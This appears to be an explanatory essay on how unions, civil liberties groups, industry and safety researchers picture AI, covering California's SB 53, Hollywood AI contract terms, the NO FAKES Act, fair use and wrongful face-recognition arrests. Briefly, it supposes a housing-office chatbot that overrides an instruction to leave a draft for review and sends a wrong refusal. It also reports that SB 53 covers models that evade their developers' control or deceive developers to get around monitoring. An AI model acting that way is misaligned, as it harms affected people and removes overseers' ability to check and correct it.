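# How creative unions, civil liberties groups, industry lobbies and safety researchers picture AI, and the regulation each seeks

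## What a mental model of AI is and how it can lead to a rule

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people associate with thinking, such as writing, recognising a face or sorting job applications. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have argued over what rules AI needs, and many organisations have lobbied them. These organisations want different laws and start from different ideas of what kind of thing AI is. Those ideas often suggest the law each organisation wants.

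Creative unions, which represent actors, writers, musicians and other artists, mostly describe AI as a machine that recombines their members' work and then competes with them for jobs. Civil liberties groups defend rights such as privacy, equal treatment and free speech, and many see AI as an error-prone instrument that police forces, employers and welfare offices use on people who cannot easily object. Industry lobbies, meaning AI developers and the trade associations that speak for them, present AI as a general-purpose tool, closer to electricity than to a weapon. Safety researchers study how advanced systems could fail or cause mass harm, and they worry most about an agent that may act against its makers' wishes.

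None of the four groups is uniform. In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated government licences for powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine sets of AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with that episode. Anthropic, a rival developer, later drafted disclosure rules and offered them to legislators. Some civil liberties groups fear government control of speech made with AI more than the software itself. Safety researchers disagree about how likely a disaster is, and many artists use AI in their own work.

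### Belief and presentation

A mental model is a working picture of how something behaves. *Mental models* (Jones, Ross and colleagues, 2011) defines it as a personal, internal representation of the outside world that people use to reason, make decisions and filter new information. The filtering matters in politics. For example, someone who thinks of a chatbot as a copying machine will hear that a new model writes good sonnets and wonder whose sonnets it was trained on.

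Anthropologists use the term folk theory for a picture of this sort that a group shares and has picked up from everyday life rather than from textbooks or experiments. The best-known example concerns thermostats. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), Kempton interviewed people in Michigan and found two accounts of how a thermostat works. In one, it senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off. In the other, it works like a gas pedal, so turning it further makes heat come out faster. Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 per cent of Americans held the gas-pedal theory, which engineers reject. People would adjust the thermostat differently depending on which theory they held, and automatic recorders in New Jersey houses picked up both patterns. In one house the setting changed when people got up, went out or went to bed. In another, somebody adjusted it at least once an hour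 whenever anyone was awake, as if trying to balance the heat by hand.

Kempton could not interview the New Jersey families, so it remains a conjecture that their theories of the thermostat explain how they set it. Bill, a Michigan man, firmly believed that a thermostat works like a gas pedal, yet he sometimes refused to turn the dial up high because it felt "sinful". Someone who saw only his dial settings would have thought he held the engineers' theory. What people do is weak evidence of what they believe when they have other motives that could produce the same act, as lobbyists do.

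The economists Denzau and North (1993), in *Shared Mental Models*, argue that when people don't know the odds, they act partly on "half-baked" theories, and that a society's institutions grow out of the theories its members share. The public already has many such theories about AI. Cheng and colleagues, in *From tools to thieves* (2025), asked Americans to complete comparisons, and their answers included an "electronic brain", a personal assistant and a wolf in sheep's clothing. Over twelve months the respondents' metaphors grew warmer and more human while their view of AI's competence fell, according to Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research. So people's pictures of AI can change for reasons other than a higher opinion of its abilities.

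Entman's *Framing* (1993) describes framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them stand out to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgment or remedy. Frames exist in the speaker's mind, the text, the audience and the wider culture, and they need not match. Braun's *Between representation and narration* contrasts the policy theorists Donald Schön and Martin Rein, who see frames as underlying structures of belief, with writers on social movements who treat framing as a resource that campaigners use on purpose. It is easier to use "mental model" for the belief and "frame" for the presentation. A trade association's testimony is then direct evidence of its frame, but only indirect evidence of what its staff think.

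*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines AI terms that have a narrow technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. "Alignment" suggests harmony between machines and human values, but in engineering it usually means training a system to optimize a limited stand-in for those values, such as a score that predicts which answers people prefer. A developer can benefit from the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues call this strategic even when the speaker is sincere, because they look at the foreseeable effects and at who gains from them. The same test would apply to a union that calls AI theft or a safety group that calls it an agent.

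A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. It is a smaller unit than a frame, but it can evoke a whole frame. One example is "stochastic parrot", a label for language models as systems that stitch together word patterns without grasping meaning. Another is the "race" to develop AI. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) points out that this metaphor stresses competition at the expense of cooperation.

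### From picture to rule in four steps

Entman's list of what frames do comes close to describing how a picture of AI leads to a legal demand. A legal remedy also needs a point where someone can act and a legal instrument that applies there. Getting from a picture of AI to a rule therefore takes four steps, which are to identify what AI is, what causes the harm, where someone could stop it, and which instrument applies there.

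How legislators picture AI narrows the rules they consider. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) traces several rules to borrowed categories. Legislators who think of AI as a product favor safety checks before sale. Those who think of it as a general-purpose technology, like steam power, regulate particular uses rather than the underlying system. Comparing AI to nuclear plants or aircraft leads to testing before deployment, and comparing it to an industrial revolution leads to subsidies for chips and talent. The paper calls this an "analogy trap" and proposes to escape it by treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. This is only a partial escape, because the fourth actor is another picture of AI with its own institutional requirements.

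An explanation of what caused a problem also suggests who, if anyone, is to blame. The political scientist Deborah Stone sorted the stories people tell about public problems into accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent causes, a scheme that Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* explains for students. A flood is accidental and nobody's fault, while a factory owner who knowingly pollutes to save money causes harm intentionally and invites a penalty. Much of the argument over AI concerns harm between these two, which nobody wanted but somebody might have prevented, and the lobbyists disagree about who that is.

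Suppose a city housing office connects a chatbot to its files and email. An official asks it to draft a reply to a tenant who has applied for a rent reduction, and to leave the draft for review. The chatbot misreads the tenant's income, writes a refusal, adds a paragraph taken almost word for word from a charity's guide, and sends it.

| What the chatbot is | What caused the harm | Where someone could stop it | Legal instrument |
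|---|---|---|---|
| A copier that recombines other people's text | The developer used the charity's guide without permission or payment | When the developer gathers text for training | Consent and payment for training material; a duty to disclose sources |
| A biased clerk who judges people from patterns in old files | The office gave it a decision it could not make fairly | Before the office puts it to work, and again on appeal | A documented review of likely harms; tests for bias; a right to a human decision |
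| A word processor that drafts what its user asks for | The office set it up badly and let a letter out unchecked | At the desk where people use it | Existing housing and discrimination law, applied to the office |
| An agent that pursues a task through steps of its own | The system overrode an instruction, and its developer had not caught the tendency | At the developer, before release | Safety tests; incident reports; a power to delay or block release |

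Each row fits the facts but leaves some out. The tenant, who has lost money, hardly appears in the copier's row. Someone who holds the agent view may care little about this letter but a good deal about what would happen if a system running a power grid disregarded an instruction in the same way.

A legislature could enact all four rules together. Conflict begins when someone uses one picture of AI to reject a rule based on another. For example, someone who pictures a chatbot as a word processor would think that testing it for dangerous tendencies before release makes as little sense as holding typewriter makers liable for libel.

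A person's picture of AI does not determine which rule they will want. Two people who both see an agent may want different things, such as a licence before training or a lawsuit after the damage. People with different pictures can also back the same bill. Supporters of California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from AI, included the Service Employees International Union and several groups concerned that AI could go rogue, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. A group can also decide which solution it wants first, then choose a story to suit. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Establishing Causality* describes causal stories as something interest groups use in debate to win policymakers over to a particular solution.

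### Fifty-five analogies

The fullest catalogue of these pictures is *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, published by the Institute for Law & AI. It collects 55 analogies and notes what each one brings to a policymaker's attention. Maas sorts them by what they describe: AI's essence (a brain, a black box), its operation (an agent, a pattern-matcher), its relation to people (a tool, an animal), its function (a judge, a weapon) and its impact (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophe). "Tool" draws attention to reliability and engineering, while "agent" draws it to goals, incentives and harmful interactions between systems. "Pattern-matcher", the category that includes the parrot, draws attention to bias and the limits of mimicry.

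Maas does not choose among the metaphors, arguing that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is a little too generous, and later in the same review Maas warns that an analogy can mislead by attributing to a technology features it lacks. People can check for some of these features, such as whether a chatbot stores copies of books or ever acts against instructions.

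According to Maas, metaphors influence policy at five stages, starting well before any legislator is involved. They affect what people invent. For example, Soviet philosophers of the 1950s rejected the comparison between man and machine, Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with", and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Metaphors also affect which scholars study a technology's effects and what methods they use. They help put problems on the regulatory agenda. Vivid talk of injuries helped the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, though it helped the campaign against "killer robots" less.

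When legislators take up an issue, a word such as "product" links it to an existing body of law. That law fits poorly with risks during development and with violations of rights that are not consumer harms. In the last stage, statutes are drafted and courts interpret them. Maas does not claim that words decide everything. In an experiment where participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus", most favoured law-and-order policies whichever description they read.

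In the mid-2000s, American judges hearing disputes over censorship by search engines tended to compare the search engines to newspaper editorials. The US Constitution protects an editor's choice of what to print, so a search company treated like an editor may rank and omit pages much as it likes. If the judges had compared search engines to telephone companies, which must carry everybody's calls, the law would have favoured limiting that freedom. The comparison gave the judges their legal reasoning, although they may also have chosen it because they already favoured the result.

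Chatbots raise a similar question under Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Maas notes that a chatbot's maker may get some of that protection if the chatbot resembles a search engine, but may be liable for any false and damaging statement if the chatbot creates its own content.

### Catastrophic-risk governance

Catastrophic-risk governance means rules to prevent frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) from causing mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control. Legislators have had to quantify each part of this definition.

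SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), sets its threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage and losses. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition combines two pictures of AI. The weapons clause fits a tool that people misuse, while the clause on evading control makes sense only if a model can act as an agent.

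Because the harm must come from a "single incident", ten thousand wrongful refusals of housing benefit, or a slow collapse in illustrators' incomes, could cost far more than $1 billion and still not count. This branch of law therefore largely excludes the harms that civil liberties groups and creative unions talk about most.

Legislation in other states is similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a Massachusetts bill also set the threshold at 50 casualties, CSIS reports, while a Michigan bill uses the older figure of 100. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a lower damage threshold of $500 million and a catch-all provision for grave harm to public safety.

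The European list is much broader than California's and covers far more of the harms a civil liberties lawyer would worry about. A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act can be the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. European developers must also assess societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.

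Both systems decide which models to cover mainly by the amount of computation used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's strictest tier starts at a tenth of that computation, and its AI Office can add individual models below that threshold. Computation serves as a proxy for danger, and outsiders can only estimate it. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS concluded that the California criteria would cover only two developers, OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year, including whether anyone other than the developer can verify them.

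Under all nine frameworks that CSIS compared, the developer writes a safety plan, publishes at least part of it, tests its models for dangerous capabilities and takes steps to reduce the risks it finds. Outside audits are more contentious. Illinois requires them, but California added an audit requirement to SB 53 and then removed it, leaving large developers only to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

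Incident reports are common, with deadlines that depend on severity. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for developers allows between two days, for disrupted infrastructure, and 15 days, for harm to health, rights or property. SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. This applies only when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

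Stronger rules would let a government stop a model from being built or released. A licensing rule would require developers to get permission first, and a blocking power would let officials intervene in a particular case. SB 53 contains neither, so a large developer may release a model as soon as it has published the required report. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement.

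In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, the White House briefly considered having the government review AI models before release. The order that followed in June asked companies only for voluntary access. That same month, the federal government used export controls, a much older tool, to bar people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

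## Creative unions: AI as a machine that copies and replaces people's work

Two American unions, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA, have done the most to turn the picture of AI as a copier into contract terms and law. The WGA, which has a western and an eastern branch, represents film and television writers. SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors, singers, broadcasters and other performers, by its own count. Both bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the Hollywood studios, and both went on strike in 2023, with AI among the main issues. The Authors Guild, an association of authors rather than a union, makes much the same complaint about books.

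### The complaint

In March 2023, before its members went on strike, the WGA explained its bargaining proposals on social media. It wrote that AI software "does not create anything" but generates "a regurgitation of what it's fed", and that plagiarism is "a feature of the AI process". That July, the Authors Guild (2023) complained that developers had copied millions of copyrighted works without permission, and that those works were now "embedded in the very fabric" of the programs.

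The actors' union SAG-AFTRA made this argument in September 2025, after reports that Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress", was looking for an agent. It said Tilly Norwood "is not an actor" but the output of a program whose developers had trained it on countless performers' work without permission or pay. The union's statement, reproduced in Pixelated Geek's *SAG-AFTRA releases statement on Synthetic Performer* (2025), added that the character has no life experience or emotion to draw on and that audiences did not seem interested. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* reported that the union also objected to "using stolen performances to put actors out of work". Tilly's creator, Eline van der Velden, asked people to welcome AI into "the wider artistic family", alongside theatre and painting. Van der Velden turned off comments on that post, Fortune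 (2025) reported.

The complaint applies even when a model doesn't repeat its sources word for word. A system that writes screenplays has to be trained on screenplays, and one that generates a convincing sob needs footage of people sobbing. Most of the people who supplied this material got nothing for it, and the finished product competes with them for work. The screenwriter John August (2023) made this case to the Federal Trade Commission for the WGA's western branch in *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI*. He compared writers to tiny businesses that each sell a distinctive voice, and accused AI companies of taking that voice and then undercutting the writer. Authors were already finding machine-made imitations of their books on Amazon.

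Training a model on scripts affects writers' pay differently from a person learning by reading them. A new human writer adds one competitor to the market, who needs to earn a living and may well join the guild. A model's owner can produce any number of drafts at very little cost. The usual reply to the unions is that human writers also learn from other people's scripts without being charged, but even someone who thinks the two kinds of learning are the same can accept that their effects on pay differ.

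### Who counts as a writer

A film writer who creates an original script earns more than one who revises somebody else's, and has a better claim to the credit. The original writer can also keep "separated rights", such as the right to publish a book version. Chatbots therefore gave studios an obvious way to save money, by generating a bad screenplay in an afternoon and paying a writer the lower rewrite rate to fix it.

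The contract that ended the WGA's 148-day strike prevents companies from using AI drafts to reduce a writer's fee or credit. Both sides agreed that AI is not a "writer" because it is not a person, as the Washington Examiner's *Hollywood writers gain protections from artificial intelligence replacements* (2023) reported. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the guild's eastern branch, WGAE, nothing that AI produces counts as "literary material". If a company gives a writer an AI draft, the draft does not count as assigned material, which affects the fee, or as source material, which affects the credit. The writer who fixes the draft is therefore the screenplay's first writer. Companies must disclose any AI material they give writers. They cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT, though a writer may choose to use one if the company consents.

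Since March, the guild had shifted from arguing that "AI does not create anything" to arguing that "AI is not a person." Better software could refute the first claim, but the second is about legal status and would hold however well a chatbot wrote. The US Copyright Office takes a related position. In January 2025 it reaffirmed that material generated entirely by AI cannot receive copyright, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI and Screenwriting*, so a studio that filmed an unedited AI script would risk rivals copying it.

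The WGAE's list would not stop a studio from generating a script with AI. During the strike, Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) compared the guild to people who want to ban planes because they like road trips. That was unfair even to the guild's opening proposal, which let studios show writers AI text as research, as they might a Wikipedia article. John Rogers, a board member of the western branch, told Haskell in *Striking writers explain why they must address AI 'plagiarism machines' now* (2023) that AI is "a tool, not an end goal or a creator". Industry lobbies also call AI a tool, so here the two sides mostly disagree about who should keep the savings from using it.

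The writers' next contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps all of these terms. The WGA's summary lists only one addition on AI. A company that licenses scripts, or the productions based on them, for training a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The summary mentions no veto or guaranteed payment. The guild describes its health fund as a key focus of the talks and expects the fund to receive at least $321 million in extra contributions.

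### Digital replicas

A digital replica is a computer-made likeness of a real person's voice, face or performance. The picture of AI as a copying machine fits replicas better than anything else AI produces, because each replica copies an identifiable person who can be asked for consent and paid. After SAG-AFTRA's strike of nearly four months in 2023, studios agreed to obtain informed consent and pay fair compensation for replicas (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*).

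The use of dead actors was a sticking point between the studios and the union. The studios offered to get consent from the estate or whoever else legally held the rights. The union wanted a firmer guarantee of consent and pay, according to Fortune (2023). People on social media called the studios' version the "Zombie Clause".

In 2024 California wrote similar protections into law. AB 2602 targets contracts in which performers sign away the right to a replica without a reasonably specific description of how the producer will use it and without a lawyer or union to advise them. AB 1836 requires the estate's consent before anyone uses a dead person's voice or likeness in a replica, and removes earlier exemptions for film and television. When the governor signed the bills, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, said nobody should fear becoming "someone else's unpaid digital puppet".

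In May 2024, SAG-AFTRA also announced its support for New York bills to regulate replica contracts, protect film jobs through the state's tax incentives, and make advertisers disclose synthetic media. Another California law, SB 683, followed in October 2025 and lets courts order the removal of an unauthorised replica while a case is under way. The same week, the union condemned OpenAI's video app Sora 2 for making rights holders opt out if they did not want their material used. "Opt-out isn't consent", the union told members, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

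The actors' 2026 contract, which runs until June 2030, mostly closes gaps in the earlier one. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the details.

| Situation | Under the 2023 contract | Under the 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| A producer builds a replica from ordinary footage, with no scan | Not spelled out | The same protections as for a scanned replica |
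| A producer uses a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start shooting from July 2027 |
| A producer uses a replica that somebody else made, such as the actor | Consent needed, with pay open to negotiation | At least the daily rate, plus reuse payments where a live actor would earn them |
| A producer wants to use a replica during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |

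Producers must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, though they need not volunteer it.

### Synthetic performers

Consent requires a specific person to ask. Tilly Norwood is not a replica of any one actor, and if countless performances went into the program, no single performer has a clear claim to the result. The actors' contract calls such a character a "synthetic", defined as a product of generative AI that gives the clear impression of being a real performer but is not recognisable as anyone in particular. It must also have no human voice and fill a role for which the producer hired no human.

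SAG-AFTRA therefore shifted its focus from requiring permission to making synthetic performers more expensive. Its commercials contract already requires anyone who casts one to pay 1.5 times the usual session fee, plus benefit contributions, The A.V. Club reported. For film and television, the union proposed a similar charge, soon known as the "Tilly tax", that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as an actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called the proposal a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios.

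The producers agreed instead that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". The contract does not define the phrase, but it requires comparing the synthetic with digital replicas as well as with live actors. A producer who argues that a stunt is too dangerous for a person must also explain why a replica of a union member would not do. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". Using a replica, however, means paying the performer it is based on.

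If a producer breaks these terms, the union can take the dispute to arbitration and seek more money than an actor would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a shooting schedule.

Members ratified the contract with 91.4 per cent of the vote, on a turnout of 19.3 per cent, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Some in the union warned that studios would face little constraint. Their worry is reasonable, because a fixed fee would have applied automatically, whereas the union now has to win an argument about value each time. The union also cannot call a strike over synthetics until 2030.

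### The NO FAKES Act

Union contracts bind only the companies that sign them. August told the FTC that companies such as Google, Facebook and OpenAI do most of the real work on AI and have no contract with the guild. A stranger who clones an actor's voice at home has no union contract either. SAG-AFTRA's main proposal for closing this gap is the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness.

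The bill would ban people from distributing unauthorised replicas and from offering products designed primarily to make them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Online platforms would have to take such replicas down, and could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work if they made no good-faith effort to do so. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, and people could contest a removal. Like the Tennessee law it draws on, it also protects record labels that have contracts with artists.

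A SAG-AFTRA letter urging Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act had drawn more than 16,000 signatures by 16 June 2026, according to *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026). Two days later, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote. In mid-July it was awaiting consideration by the full Senate, according to *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (Siler, 2026).

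Four senators on the committee, from both parties, raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Technology companies are split. TikTok and YouTube support the bill, while the trade group NetChoice expects it to make platforms remove lawful material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also opposes it. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms of replicas.

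NetChoice worries that platforms have an incentive to remove lawful parodies, because leaving up an illegal replica risks a large penalty, while taking down a parody risks little more than an annoyed user. The exemption for parody helps that user only if they bother to contest the removal.

### Training data and fair use

The unions' most ambitious demand concerns the material that goes into a model. They want developers to ask permission before training on people's work, pay for it, and disclose what they used. In the United States much depends on fair use, the doctrine that lets people copy protected works without the owner's consent in some circumstances, such as quoting a novel in a review. Courts decide each case by weighing four factors:

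- the purpose of the copying, and especially whether it produces something new
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the copier took
- the effect on the market for the original

Developers rely heavily on the first factor, arguing that a chatbot is very different from the books it was trained on. They can point to *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which the courts allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search service that showed readers only snippets. The Authors Guild replies that Google was helping people find books, while AI developers copy books to build programs that mimic them.

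American judges have not settled the matter. A federal court rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' material to build a legal research tool, though the tool searched for cases and did not write anything. In November 2025, both branches of the WGA and SAG-AFTRA joined a brief supporting that decision on appeal.

In June 2025 two judges in California ruled on whether training chatbots on books was fair use. One found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The other ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their sales, but suggested that a flood of machine-made books could often defeat a fair use defence. The second judge's reasoning may help the unions more than the claim about regurgitation does,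 though it works only if the machine-made books are good enough to sell.

Film writers face a further problem because, as August explained to the FTC, they write scripts for hire and the studios own the copyright. If the courts decided that training requires a licence, the fees would go to the studios first. The A.V. Club's *Writers Guild demands studios start suing tech companies for AI plagiarism* describes how the WGA had to ask the studios in December 2024 to act against AI companies, after reports that researchers had fed dialogue from subtitle files into their models.

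The new clauses on training licences at least require studios to tell the unions when they make a deal. The actors' version applies only when a producer licenses performances for money to an unaffiliated company that is training a publicly available commercial system. A studio that trained a model for its own use would not have to give this notice.

Creative unions demand disclosure because writers can hardly ask for payment if they do not know whose work a developer used. EFF disputes this demand. The WGAE has endorsed two federal bills on disclosure. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act would make developers disclose all the copyrighted works in their training data. The TRAIN Act would let rights holders who believe in good faith that a developer copied their work subpoena its training records. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that the developer had copied the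 work unless the developer proved otherwise.

In Britain the main fight took place in Parliament. British copyright exceptions are narrower than fair use, and in December 2024 the government proposed a new one that would let developers train on protected works unless the owners opted out. More than a thousand musicians responded with *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios. The House of Lords voted several times to make developers disclose what they had used, and the Commons refused each time. The resulting law, passed in June 2025, required the government only to publish an economic assessment and a report. British artists were defending a consent rule they believed they already had, while American unions are trying to limit an exception that some courts have already applied to AI.

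### Why fear a poor copy?

In its statement on Tilly Norwood, SAG-AFTRA claims that audiences are not interested in computer-generated performers and that these performers will put actors out of work. The two claims are in tension, because if the first is true, a studio that replaced its actors would lose its audience and have to hire the actors back.

In 2023, Rogers told Haskell that language models "don't really write", and that the danger came from executives who would use them to disrupt the industry and leave writers to deal with the damage. *A.I. is one of the main reasons that Hollywood writers are on strike* (Coyle, 2023) reports the complaint that people were using AI against writers "to create mediocrity". The comedian and screenwriter Adam Conover worried that companies would use technology that is "not in fact very good" to undermine working conditions.

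A studio could plausibly use even a bad generated script to cut a writer's pay. Suppose it pays $100,000 for an original draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. If it can pass off a generated draft as the original and hire the writer only for the rewrite, it saves $60,000, even if the writer has to discard every line. Studios may also accept somewhat worse work if it is much cheaper, particularly for shows that people watch while doing something else.

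The unions' demands fit this account, and they don't depend on the software being good. The 2023 writers' contract removes the saving in this example, and the Tilly tax would have done the same for actors. According to Swezey, Crabtree-Ireland told an audience of trade unionists that hiring people had to make financial sense for employers.

But the answer explains lower pay and a few bad years better than it explains permanent replacement. If AI output stayed poor, studios that used human writers and actors would have better films to sell. Lasting job losses are much more likely if AI is nearly as good as the people it replaces.

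AI systems in 2026 do more than copy. They write working software to new specifications and prove mathematical results that nobody had proved before, so they could not have found the answers in their training data. They can still reproduce long passages of some books. Their success with proofs also may not carry over to screenplays, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, while nobody has a comparable test for whether a joke is funny. AI may therefore be slower to match good screenwriters than good programmers, but the claim that it only copies is no longer a good reason to expect that.

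Union leaders sometimes raise concerns about AI that go beyond copying. When California's governor signed the replica laws, Fran Drescher, then SAG-AFTRA's president, warned of a threat to workers "in all fields" and called for careful thought about technology's long-term impact on humanity. The union also supported SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that the governor vetoed that month, and the WGAE has endorsed a bill against discriminatory algorithms in hiring.

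Better AI will affect the unions' protections unevenly. The rule that AI cannot be a "writer" and an actor's right to refuse a replica apply however good the AI is. The "significant additional value" test will weaken as synthetic performers improve, because producers will find it easier to meet. Comparing synthetics with replicas partly offsets this, since the same advances improve both. The case for paying people whose work trained the models may even get stronger, because AI-written books that people want to buy do more damage to the market for human-written ones.

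## Civil liberties groups: AI as an instrument of power or of speech

Civil liberties groups often speak for people who cannot resist AI as actors and writers can, by refusing a scan or going on strike. A man whom police facial recognition picks out of a database of old driving licences has no contract to enforce, and he may never learn that the search took place. In the United States, these groups include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sues governments over constitutional rights; the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights organisations; and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, does similar work in Europe. All four tend to see AI as an error-prone statistical system in the hands of powerful institutions.

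EFF defends many of the same rights but often pictures AI differently, as software people use to write, draw, argue and publish. In this view, a law against an AI tool may end up restricting speech.

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI plan and received 10,068 replies. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted the replies into six outlooks and placed the Leadership Conference and EFF under the same one, "Public Interest AI". The Leadership Conference blamed AI for wrongful arrests, refused loans and worse health care, and asked for legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments. EFF focused on government purchasing and wanted agencies to take public comments before adopting AI, partly to "weed out bogus products". The label fits both filings because both concern what institutions do to people. It would fit the two groups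 less well on copyright or the right to publish software.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a shoplifter took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes how police sent a blurry still from the store's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition search returned an expired driving licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match. Detroit officers then showed the photo in a lineup to a security contractor who had not been in the store that day and had only watched the same video. A detective applied for a warrant without telling the magistrate how weak this evidence was. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours.

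The lineup added almost no evidence, though it seemed to corroborate the software's match. The software had searched for a face resembling the one in the video, so a witness who knew the thief only from that video was quite likely to choose the same face. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this "a rigged lineup".

Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures. The main changes are:

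- Police may not hold a lineup on the strength of a face recognition result alone, or seek a warrant based only on a result and a lineup.
- A detective who wants a warrant must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign off.
- Analysts must record the quality of the photo they searched with, and how many other photos of the same person were in the database but did not come up.
- If anyone is charged, the prosecutor must receive these records, which the defence may then be able to obtain.
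- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Williams welcomed the safeguards but told reporters that "what we would like for them to do is not use it at all" (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). In its summary, the ACLU similarly praises the new rules as the best in the country for police departments that insist on using the technology, but calls any police use "deeply problematic".

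At least nine wrongful arrests involving face recognition had been documented in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy photo of a hooded man with a partly covered face. Most of the nine were Black, though police also jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

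Nine is a small number compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police made with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, but nobody knows how many other mistakes there have been. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, told White that people arrested on a face match and a lineup often come under heavy pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record. Wrongly accused people who plead guilty are unlikely to be counted.

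### Error rates since *Gender Shades*

The best-known evidence of bias in face software comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each person's skin type using a dermatologist's scale. They then tested whether three commercial systems could identify each face as male or female. The systems were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent of the time. Two data sets that researchers commonly used to test such software consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6 and 86.2 per cent), which helps explain how developers could have overlooked the problem.

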